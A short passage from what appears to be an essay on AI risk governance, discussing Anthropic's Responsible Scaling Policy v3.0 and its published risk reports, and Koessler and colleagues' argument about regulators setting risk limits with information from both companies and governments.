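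Developers have begun to share their reasoning with outsiders. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to publishing reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, how much of that risk the models add, and why it decided to continue. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a section on external review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the aim as being candid even when a model poses a serious risk but adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Like the coroner, who couldn't ground the Nimrod, outsiders can use such reports to challenge a decision but can't enforce a better one.

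Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits, but admit that checking compliance would take a lot of expertise. Setting limits also requires information from both companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and how vulnerable society is. In the invented case, the company could document its £15m and survey users about their £60m, but it would need a government's help to judge whether 1 in 100,000 was roughly right.
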